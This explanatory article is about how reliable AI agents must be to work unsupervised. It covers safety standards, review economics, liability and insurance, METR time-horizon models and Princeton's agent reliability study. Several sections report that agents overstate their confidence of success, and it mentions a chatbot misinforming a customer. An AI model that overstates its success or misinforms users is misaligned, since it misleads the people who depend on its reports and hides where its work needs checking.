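IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. It sets separate targets for systems that act rarely and those that act often or continuously. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, "rarely" means no more than once a year. An emergency shutdown system might act that rarely.

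For systems used rarely, the targets concern failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives a range of one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 demands for SIL 3, and one in 10,000 to 100,000 for SIL 4. For systems used frequently or continuously, the targets concern dangerous failures per hour, from one in 100,000 hours at the lenient end of SIL 1 to one in a billion hours at the strict end of SIL 4. Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change* points out that the standard doesn't specify which level an application needs. Engineers have to work that out from the risk.

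Whether failures are counted per demand or per hour makes a large difference for agents. An agent that gets 99.999% of its actions right is as reliable per action as a SIL 4 system that acts once a year. But if it takes 100 actions an hour, it fails about once every 1,000 hours. If all those failures were dangerous, the rate would be 100 times the limit for SIL 1, the least strict level.

### The claim that agents need three to five nines

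In a post about their research, Rabanser and colleagues argue that autonomous work in high-stakes settings would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before users could ignore how an agent fails. They were responding to the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach that accuracy, although they add that time will tell.

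By the break-even rule, if a $5 review catches 80% of errors, an agent needs 99.9% reliability when a failure costs $6,250 and 99.999% when it costs $625,000. These are plausible losses for "high-stakes" work, so the claim is reasonable for many such uses.

Much other work needs far less reliability. On the same assumptions, 90% is enough if a failure costs less than $62.50, and 99% is enough below $625. An agent that sorts support requests can work unsupervised even if it sends some to the wrong team, as long as that team can forward them in a few seconds. Less reliability is also needed when review is expensive. If a lawyer charges $300 to check a document and catches 80% of errors, 99% is enough if an error costs up to $37,500, provided the work is worth doing at that error rate.

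Even five nines would be too few for the company that one failure could bankrupt, because at 500 actions a day its agent would fail about once every 200 days. The range from three to five nines therefore fits some high-stakes work and should not be required for every unsupervised action. The range also applies only if failures come without warning. An agent that could identify its doubtful cases would need fewer nines overall, because a person could check only those cases.

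### Whether matching people is enough

People make mistakes too, and companies let them act without checking everything they do. An agent that replaces an unsupervised person could be acceptable with a higher error rate than that person's, or it could need a much lower one.

Suppose a clerk gets 1% of payments wrong and each mistake loses $500 on average, so mistakes cost $5 per payment. If an agent does the work for $5 less per payment, the company breaks even when the agent's mistakes cost $10 per payment. At $500 per mistake, the agent could get 2% of payments wrong, twice the clerk's rate. But if the agent's mistakes cost $5,000 each because they take longer to find, its error rate must be below 0.2%, a fifth of the clerk's, for the company to save money.

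Matching people's error rates is a good test when the agent makes similar mistakes, in similar numbers, and existing checks catch them about as well, but a poor one when the agent works much faster or makes the same mistake everywhere at once. A thousand copies of an agent might all misread the same invoice format on the same morning, which a thousand clerks are unlikely to do. The agent's errors may also look different from those that colleagues and accounting controls usually catch.

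Sometimes the human error rate is too high. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI checks on US food-benefit payments and asked how many jurisdictions would reach a target error rate. If a jurisdiction's existing staff miss the target, an agent that only matched them would miss it too. When reviewers corrected every real error that the AI flagged, instead of 60%, the number of jurisdictions reaching the target with AI checks rose only from 17 to 21. Other errors remained because the AI could not detect them.

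British regulators also started from an existing record, the accident rate of their time, when they set limits for aviation. The FAA adopted numerical limits mainly to keep a growing number of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. But it doesn't set a comparable number for pilots, because it considers it unfeasible to estimate how often crews make errors. If nobody has measured how often people fail at a task, it is hard to check a promise that an agent will be as reliable as they are.

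### Who bears the loss

A company that uses the break-even rule to decide when to drop review minimises only the losses it bears itself. If customers bear the losses, the company's *L* is close to zero and almost any error rate seems acceptable. Liability law can make the company bear those losses.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned flights that Jake Moffatt booked after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But a page on the airline's website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

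The tribunal rejected this. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The test was whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, so a chatbot that erred as rarely as an employee would not automatically have met it.

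If each wrong answer costs a company C$812, a review costs C$5 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the company should keep reviewing such answers if more than about 0.8% of them are wrong. But many misled customers never make a claim. If only one in ten does, the company's average loss per wrong answer falls to about C$81 and it can tolerate an error rate of nearly 8% without review, while customers bear the rest of the loss. Contract terms might also shift the loss to customers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal did not settle whether they could, because Air Canada relied on its terms without supplying the relevant text.

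Insurance spreads losses that would ruin one company across many policyholders. This works well when failures are independent and insurers can estimate how common they are. AI agents make both conditions harder to meet. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers have few past claims from which to set prices, and that some worry that one model could cause losses at many companies at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million to $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at the same time.

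Some insurers have responded by trying to exclude AI from their policies. In 2025, Great American and W. R. Berkley were among those that asked US regulators for permission to do so. Berkley's proposal would have excluded any claim resulting from any use of AI, as The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

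More insurers have since applied to use these exclusions, but Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that nobody will know how widely they apply until policies come up for renewal. Many policies don't mention AI at all, and Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputes over claims.

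Most cyber insurers are clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal, and Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell policies for failures such as poor model performance. But cyber policies usually require a security breach, so they may not cover an expensive decision by an agent that was working as designed and using access the company gave it on purpose.

A company that can't get insurance has to bear the full loss, and its business customers may refuse to deal with it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that for many businesses, activities they can't insure are effectively prohibited. So an agent could be reliable enough to satisfy the break-even rule and still not be allowed to work alone, because its owner can't persuade an insurer that it is that reliable.

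## How errors add up over long tasks

An agent that is reliable enough for a single action may not be reliable enough for a long task. In the earlier example, an agent that got each step right 99% of the time completed a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Its chance of avoiding any error fell to half by the 69th step. To complete the whole task 99% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

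Small improvements in per-step reliability therefore matter a lot. Raising it from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate and doubles the number of steps the agent can take before an error becomes more likely than not, from about 69 to about 138.

Real tasks may not meet the assumptions behind these figures, which are that every step must succeed, that the agent never fixes its mistakes, and that errors are independent. Some mistakes are harmless. For example, an agent that looks for a file in the wrong folder loses only a few seconds. If only 20 of the 100 steps can ruin the result, the agent succeeds about 82% of the time.

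Repairs help even more. If the agent notices and fixes 90% of its own errors, only one step in 1,000 does lasting harm, and the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. The formula is the same as for human review, *e* × (1 − *c*), with the agent as its own reviewer. But the agent can only repair errors it can undo, and it can't undo deleting a database along with its backups.

Dependence between errors can make a long task either more or less likely to succeed. Suppose an agent makes one error per 100 steps on average. If its errors are independent, about 37% of 100-step runs are error-free. If they come in bursts of five, because each initial mistake leads to four more, there is only one burst per 500 steps on average, and about 82% of runs are error-free. When a single error is enough to ruin a task, the later errors in a burst don't change the outcome. They do more harm when the agent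 could have recovered from the initial mistake but builds on it instead.

How quickly success falls as tasks get longer is therefore something that researchers have to measure.

### The time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. It summarises an agent's results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

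*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. One of the hardest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the average time of those who succeeded as each task's length. Each agent then attempted every task about eight times, and software scored the attempts.

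The researchers fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve gives the chance of success as

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 80%. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve.

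The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and does not show how long an agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of updated results and explanations, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does a thousand one-hour maths problems make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. (Someone who needs all thousand answers to be right still has the problem of compounding errors.)

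The people who set the task lengths also knew little about the projects beforehand, so an hour on METR's scale is closer to an hour of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did.

In the original measurements, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025), doubling about every seven months. Growth has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's older tasks had become too easy to measure such models, and in May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were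 unreliable.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, or more than three working days, fails half the time on tasks of that length. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, though both doubled at nearly the same rate. At that ratio, the same agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 4.5 to 7 hours. A 20% error rate would still be too high for the break-even examples in the previous section, where dropping a $5 review made sense only at error rates of 12.5% or less.

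### A constant rate of failure

METR did not have enough tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates, so estimating them requires a model of how success falls as tasks get longer. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the simplest such model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He took it from survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail. The model uses the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task if it has not already failed, and assumes that this rate stays the same throughout the task.

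Success then declines in the same way as radioactivity. Each agent has a half-life, equal to its 50% horizon, and its success rate halves each time the task grows by that length, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%. This helps to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

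In this model, the horizon for a success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. High-reliability horizons therefore reach any given length later than the 50% horizon does.

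Ord found that the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system in that data, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

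The constant-hazard model described people less accurately. People in METR's tests succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they should have succeeded about 6% of the time at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that METR had combined people of different abilities. The less able would fail mostly on shorter tasks, so the more able would account for most of the successes on long tasks, and the combined success rate would fall more slowly than any one person's.

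### A falling rate of failure

The hazard is probably not constant for agents either, as Ord conceded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. An analysis by Gus Hamilton changed his mind. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a common model in survival analysis, which gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ).

Here λ sets the scale, so a larger λ means longer horizons, and *k* sets how the hazard changes during the task. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's original model. The hazard falls over time if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found that *k* was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

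Ord was convinced because *k* was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter can always fit the data at least as well.

With *k* at 0.6, the hazard falls to about 40% of its earlier value each time the agent gets ten times further into a task. This helps on very long tasks. At ten times its 50% horizon, such an agent succeeds about 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for an agent with a constant hazard.

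On short tasks it is a disadvantage. Two agents with the same 50% horizon face the same total risk up to that length, but if the hazard falls, more of the risk comes near the beginning. Suppose both have a 27-hour horizon and work on tasks of 2.7 hours. The agent with a constant hazard fails about 7% of the time, and the one whose hazard falls fails about 16% of the time. The second agent therefore reaches a 1% chance of failure much sooner, which makes its 99% horizon shorter:

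| Required success rate | Horizon if *k* = 1 | Horizon if *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

These figures come from applying the two formulas to METR's longest measured horizon. They are not measurements, and the lower rows depend almost entirely on the choice of curve.

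### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Curves that fit the data about equally well can give very different horizons. According to Ord, METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Multiplying the table's 84 seconds by 20 gives 28 minutes, a little more than the constant-hazard model gives.

The factor of 20 also depends on how steep the fitted curve is. If an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is near the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found, the log-logistic formula gives a 99% horizon of about eight minutes for a 50% horizon of 27 hours. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. An agent that completes three-day tasks half the time might be 99% reliable only on tasks that take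 a person up to a minute and a half, or it might be that reliable on tasks of up to half an hour.

Better measurements would be hard to make. METR explains that it would need many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. If the scoring software wrongly rejects correct answers on one task in 100, even a perfect agent would appear to succeed only 99% of the time.

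The growth of the 99% horizon may be easier to predict than its length. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. Hamilton's analysis gives some support for this, since he found that *k* changed little as models improved, while λ rose. If *k* stays constant, a larger λ in a Weibull curve lengthens the horizon at every success rate by the same factor, so the 99% horizon will double whenever the 50% horizon does, whatever its present length.

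### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

The curves compare an agent's success on different tasks of different lengths. They don't show when it fails within a task, so a falling hazard doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the hazard seem to fall even if it was constant within each task.

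Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its chance of failing in the first hour is about 28%. For attempts still running after ten hours, the chance of failing in the eleventh is only about 7%. The chance falls because nearly all the attempts at the harder tasks have already failed, even though the agent's hourly chance of failure on any given task stays the same.

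In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to its 50% horizon. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR currently makes six attempts per task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six attempts would have the same result only about 3% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern more widely when they reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. If attempts were independent and only task length mattered, a model's repeated attempts at a task should all have had the same outcome about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%.

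The success rate at a given task length depends heavily on how many tasks of that length an agent can do at all, as well as on how often it slips. This weakens the link between long tasks and reliability, because some failures that look like accumulated slips come from a lack of skill. It also means that a company that wants an agent to do one recurring task alone can't rely on the average success rate for tasks of that length, since the agent may succeed at that particular task nearly always or almost never.

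### Whether agents recover from their mistakes

Kwa and colleagues looked for recovery from mistakes more directly by reading the records of failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 had done so in only 2 of 32. The researchers considered a greater ability to adapt to mistakes one of the main reasons time horizons had grown, along with greater reliability and better reasoning and tool use.

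Repeating a failed action is one way a mistake can cause more, and o1 did this much less than GPT-4. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. For an unsupervised agent, giving up may be the better way to fail, provided it reports that the work is unfinished. The comparison is limited because o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and because both models are now far behind the best.

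Hamilton's estimates seem to point the other way. If people have a lower *k* because they are better at correcting mistakes, agents that learned to recover should have moved closer to the human value, but *k* stayed near 0.6. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like people in this respect, because its 50% horizon was very long while its performance at 80% was only average. But its estimated *k* was similar to that of other agents, and its λ was similar to that of people. Ord found this puzzling and thought noise in the data might explain it.

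But better recovery does not necessarily change *k*. In the 100-step example, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors cuts its failure rate tenfold at every step. This would raise λ and leave *k* unchanged, which is what Hamilton observed. His results are therefore compatible with agents having become much better at recovering from errors.

Recovery also depends on whether the agent can tell that something has gone wrong. A command that fails usually returns an error message, while a wrong figure in a report may produce no warning. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information. They rated METR's longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although performance improved at similar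 rates on both. An agent may therefore recover less often in ordinary office work than in software tests that give quick feedback.

### Disputes over METR's measurements

Difficulty rises less regularly with task length than METR's curve implies. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of all 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty generally rose with length, but it hardly rose at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflected much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Curves that allowed for this flat stretch predicted results on new groups of tasks better than a version of METR's curve did, on all 12 of the study's measures.

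A flat stretch makes horizons very sensitive to the required success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 86% of two-minute tasks and 84% of 30-minute tasks. Raising the required rate from 84% to 86% then shortens its horizon from 30 minutes to two minutes. Most of the range of possible 99% horizons given above, from 84 seconds to 28 minutes, falls within this stretch. Neither the Weibull nor the log-logistic curve can have such a flat stretch, which is another reason to distrust their estimates of the 99% horizon.

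The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts, usually from a handful of people, and relies on expert estimates where it has no usable times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, carried this uncertainty through to the final results. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

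The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the horizons equally leaves their growth unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more able people, which would make those tasks seem too short and might change the doubling time.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the horizons are far too long to describe real work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research tasks. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's.

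Part of that difference arises because Naam extrapolated the models' horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of using METR's measurements of those models. For the best models in September 2026, this gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes. But METR's own figure in November, up to 27 hours, was for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is 4 to 6 times shorter than that, it is still roughly 20 to 35 times as long as OpenAI's. So a large gap remains even without the extrapolation, and some of it could be because real research tasks are messier.

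Horizons also differ between kinds of work. A note by METR (2026) on the measure's limitations reports that horizons are fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because agents perceive images poorly. At that ratio, a 27-hour horizon for software would correspond to a horizon of about 16 to 40 minutes for screen-based work.

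For some work, a task's length is a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed. METR's note mentions that OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs where price is a rough guide to the hours a job takes. Nguyen and Fithian cite similar findings for video understanding and for a broad range of economically useful tasks. The evidence that longer tasks bring more failures is therefore strongest for software, and in these other kinds of work, giving an agent shorter tasks may do little to make it dependable.

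## How consistent and self-aware current agents are

Average accuracy doesn't measure whether an agent will succeed each time or whether it can tell when it has failed. A company that wants an agent to do the same job every night needs to know both.

Suppose that, of the two equally accurate agents described earlier, agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent B always solves the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 10. A has only a 59% chance of succeeding on all five of five attempts at a task, while B always does so if the task is one of its 90.

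Two measures distinguish such agents. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at the same task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds every time. Over five attempts, A's pass@5 is 99.999% and its pass^5 is 59%, while both of B's are 90%. Pass@k is useful when someone can pick a good attempt from several, for instance by testing each version of a program. An unsupervised agent that issues refunds gets one attempt per customer. If five customers make the same request, pass^5 is the chance that it handles all five correctly.

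Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton use a measure called outcome consistency. If an agent's success rate on a task is *p*, its score on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. The score on a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A has an outcome consistency of 0.64 and agent B has 1. An agent that fails at everything also gets 1, so outcome consistency means little without the agent's accuracy.

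### The Princeton study

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. People typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the group used the remaining 26.

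According to the paper, each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reran the tasks with changes. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword the instructions the way a hurried customer might, with typos and abbreviations. They made tool calls fail at random, mostly through timeouts, server errors and refused requests. They also renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it had succeeded. GPT-4o also checked records of the agents' work for broken rules.

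These are the most important of the study's twelve measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

| Property | Measure | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task |
| Consistency | Trajectory | It takes the same actions in the same order each time |
| Consistency | Resources | It uses the same time and money each time |
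| Robustness | Faults, environment, prompt | Accuracy doesn't fall when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time, and so on for other levels |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Every success has higher confidence than every failure |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent breaks no rules |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose slightly over two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable on GAIA than the models before them.

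### Repeated attempts at the same task

GPT-5.5 answers 62.8% of GAIA questions correctly and has an outcome consistency of 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Over five attempts, a question scores 0.36 if the agent gets it right four times and 0.04 if it gets it right three times. A score of 0.60 therefore means that GPT-5.5 got between 42% and 63% of the questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was more consistent, scoring 0.84, which means it had mixed results on about 17% to 25% of the questions.

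Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829 on 26 tasks. The paper describes five attempts per task, but these figures fit three. Three attempts per task make 78 in total, and 62 successes would give 79.5%, whereas no whole number of successes in 130 attempts would. If each task was attempted three times, GPT-5.5 would have had mixed results on five tasks. It would have succeeded at least once on 23 or 24 tasks (a pass@3 of about 90%) but every time on only 18 or 19 (a pass^3 of about 70%).

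By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2, released four months earlier, had mixed results on six tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, had them on seven. The number of unpredictable tasks therefore fell by only two in two years. But Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model an accuracy of 20.5%, so it was consistent mainly because it nearly always failed, whereas GPT-5.5 is consistent mainly because it nearly always succeeds. Outcome consistency hardly reflects this change, which is a large improvement for a company that wants to let an agent work unsupervised.

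The same pattern is starker on GAIA. The least accurate model in the study gets 12.9% of the questions right and Gemini 3.5 Flash gets 79.2% right, yet both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

Older reports of the study give lower consistency figures because the preprint's formula had a mistake. It gave a score of zero to any task on which the attempts did not all have the same outcome, so four successes in five attempts scored no better than three. The final paper uses a corrected formula.

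An agent's results can vary even when nothing about the task has changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where the model allowed this. The remaining variation comes from sources such as tiny rounding differences that depend on how many other requests a server is handling. Agents may need a higher temperature to perform at their best, so the researchers warn that their results could overestimate how consistent agents are in practice.

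The agents mostly chose the same kinds of actions each time but took them in different orders. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for consistency in the kinds of actions it chose and 0.61 for consistency in their order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The group suggests that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their attempts differ more.

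On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, outcome consistency on GAIA rises from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the score for the order of actions falls from 0.71 to 0.61, so the combined consistency score rises only from 0.72 to 0.76. A bank that has to explain every step to an auditor may care about the order, but for a company that only needs the right answer, the newer model has improved more than the combined score suggests.

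Real agents fall between A and B, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. A company can therefore learn a lot by running its own task several times before relying on an agent, though a few successes can't establish that the failure rate is very low.

### Tool faults and reworded requests

Most models handled faulty tools and changed formats well. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash lost no accuracy in either case, while GPT-5.5 lost none with faulty tools and 4% with changed formats.

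However, the fault test was easier than it sounds. The group injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, before it passes an error to the agent. The agent would have to handle an error in only about 2% of calls. The group says its tests cover a small part of what can change around a working agent, and leave out events such as a company reorganising its database.

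Rewording did more damage. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88% of its accuracy on GAIA when GPT-4o rephrased the questions, so it answered about 70% correctly instead of 79%. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had kept only 69%, so this weakness is shrinking. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions, which limits the effect of a misreading, while on the open web a slightly different reading can lead to a different search.

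Some of the loss may come from faulty rewordings rather than from the agents. The paper describes an automatic filter that removed rewordings shorter than ten characters, but no human check that the rest kept every detail. If GPT-4o dropped a date or made a request ambiguous, even a careful person might have got the answer wrong.

### Whether agents know when they have failed

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that gets 80% of its tasks right and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it got wrong. An agent that reports 60% confidence after every success and 40% after every failure is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, so a user could find every mistake by looking at the tasks with 40% confidence.

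The discrimination score is the chance that an agent's confidence is higher on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. Random confidence ratings would score about 0.5. This score matters more to a company that wants a person to check only the doubtful cases.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The dashboard's figures for four models show how uneven this is:

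| Model and test | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The Gemini figures suggest that an agent's calibration can improve without the agent getting better at judging its own work. An agent that always claims 100% confidence has a calibration score equal to its accuracy, because its confidence is too high by exactly its failure rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes very close to this on both tests. Its calibration could have improved only because its accuracy rose towards a level of confidence that was always high. Its discrimination scores, which are near 0.5, fit that explanation.

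GPT-5.5's confidence does seem to be somewhat informative about whether its answers are right. On GAIA, it is right 62.8% of the time and has a discrimination score of 0.76 and a calibration score of 0.88, far above the calibration score it would get by always being certain. Claude Opus 4.5 was notably well calibrated on GAIA, and Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident there. Rabanser and colleagues think newer training methods have reduced overconfidence, which may be true of these models even if it is not true of Google's.

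The calculation also weakens the claim that the study's measures are independent of accuracy. The overall score measures predictability with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. For an agent that is always certain it will succeed, this too equals accuracy, so a third of the overall score can rise with accuracy alone.

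Other research also finds that agents are overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task separated successes from failures better than estimates made by reviewing the finished work, even though the agent had less information. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

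The Princeton group asked agents only afterwards and didn't tell them to look for mistakes, so agents might do better if asked differently. The group chose this method because anyone using a commercial model can apply it. Some alternatives require access to a model's internal workings, which companies rarely give, and others require a second model or a large set of labelled examples.

Better performance doesn't necessarily make a model better at judging its own accuracy either. Scale Labs reports that on SciPredict, a test of whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, background notes from experts often made models much more accurate, but their confidence frequently stayed the same. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* similarly describes a model that set records on several tests but had difficulty distinguishing what it could answer correctly from what it could not.

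Mistakes in a test can also make an agent look overconfident. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and says so is marked as confident but wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration score was 0.56 on the original τ-bench tasks and 0.77 on the 26 verified tasks.

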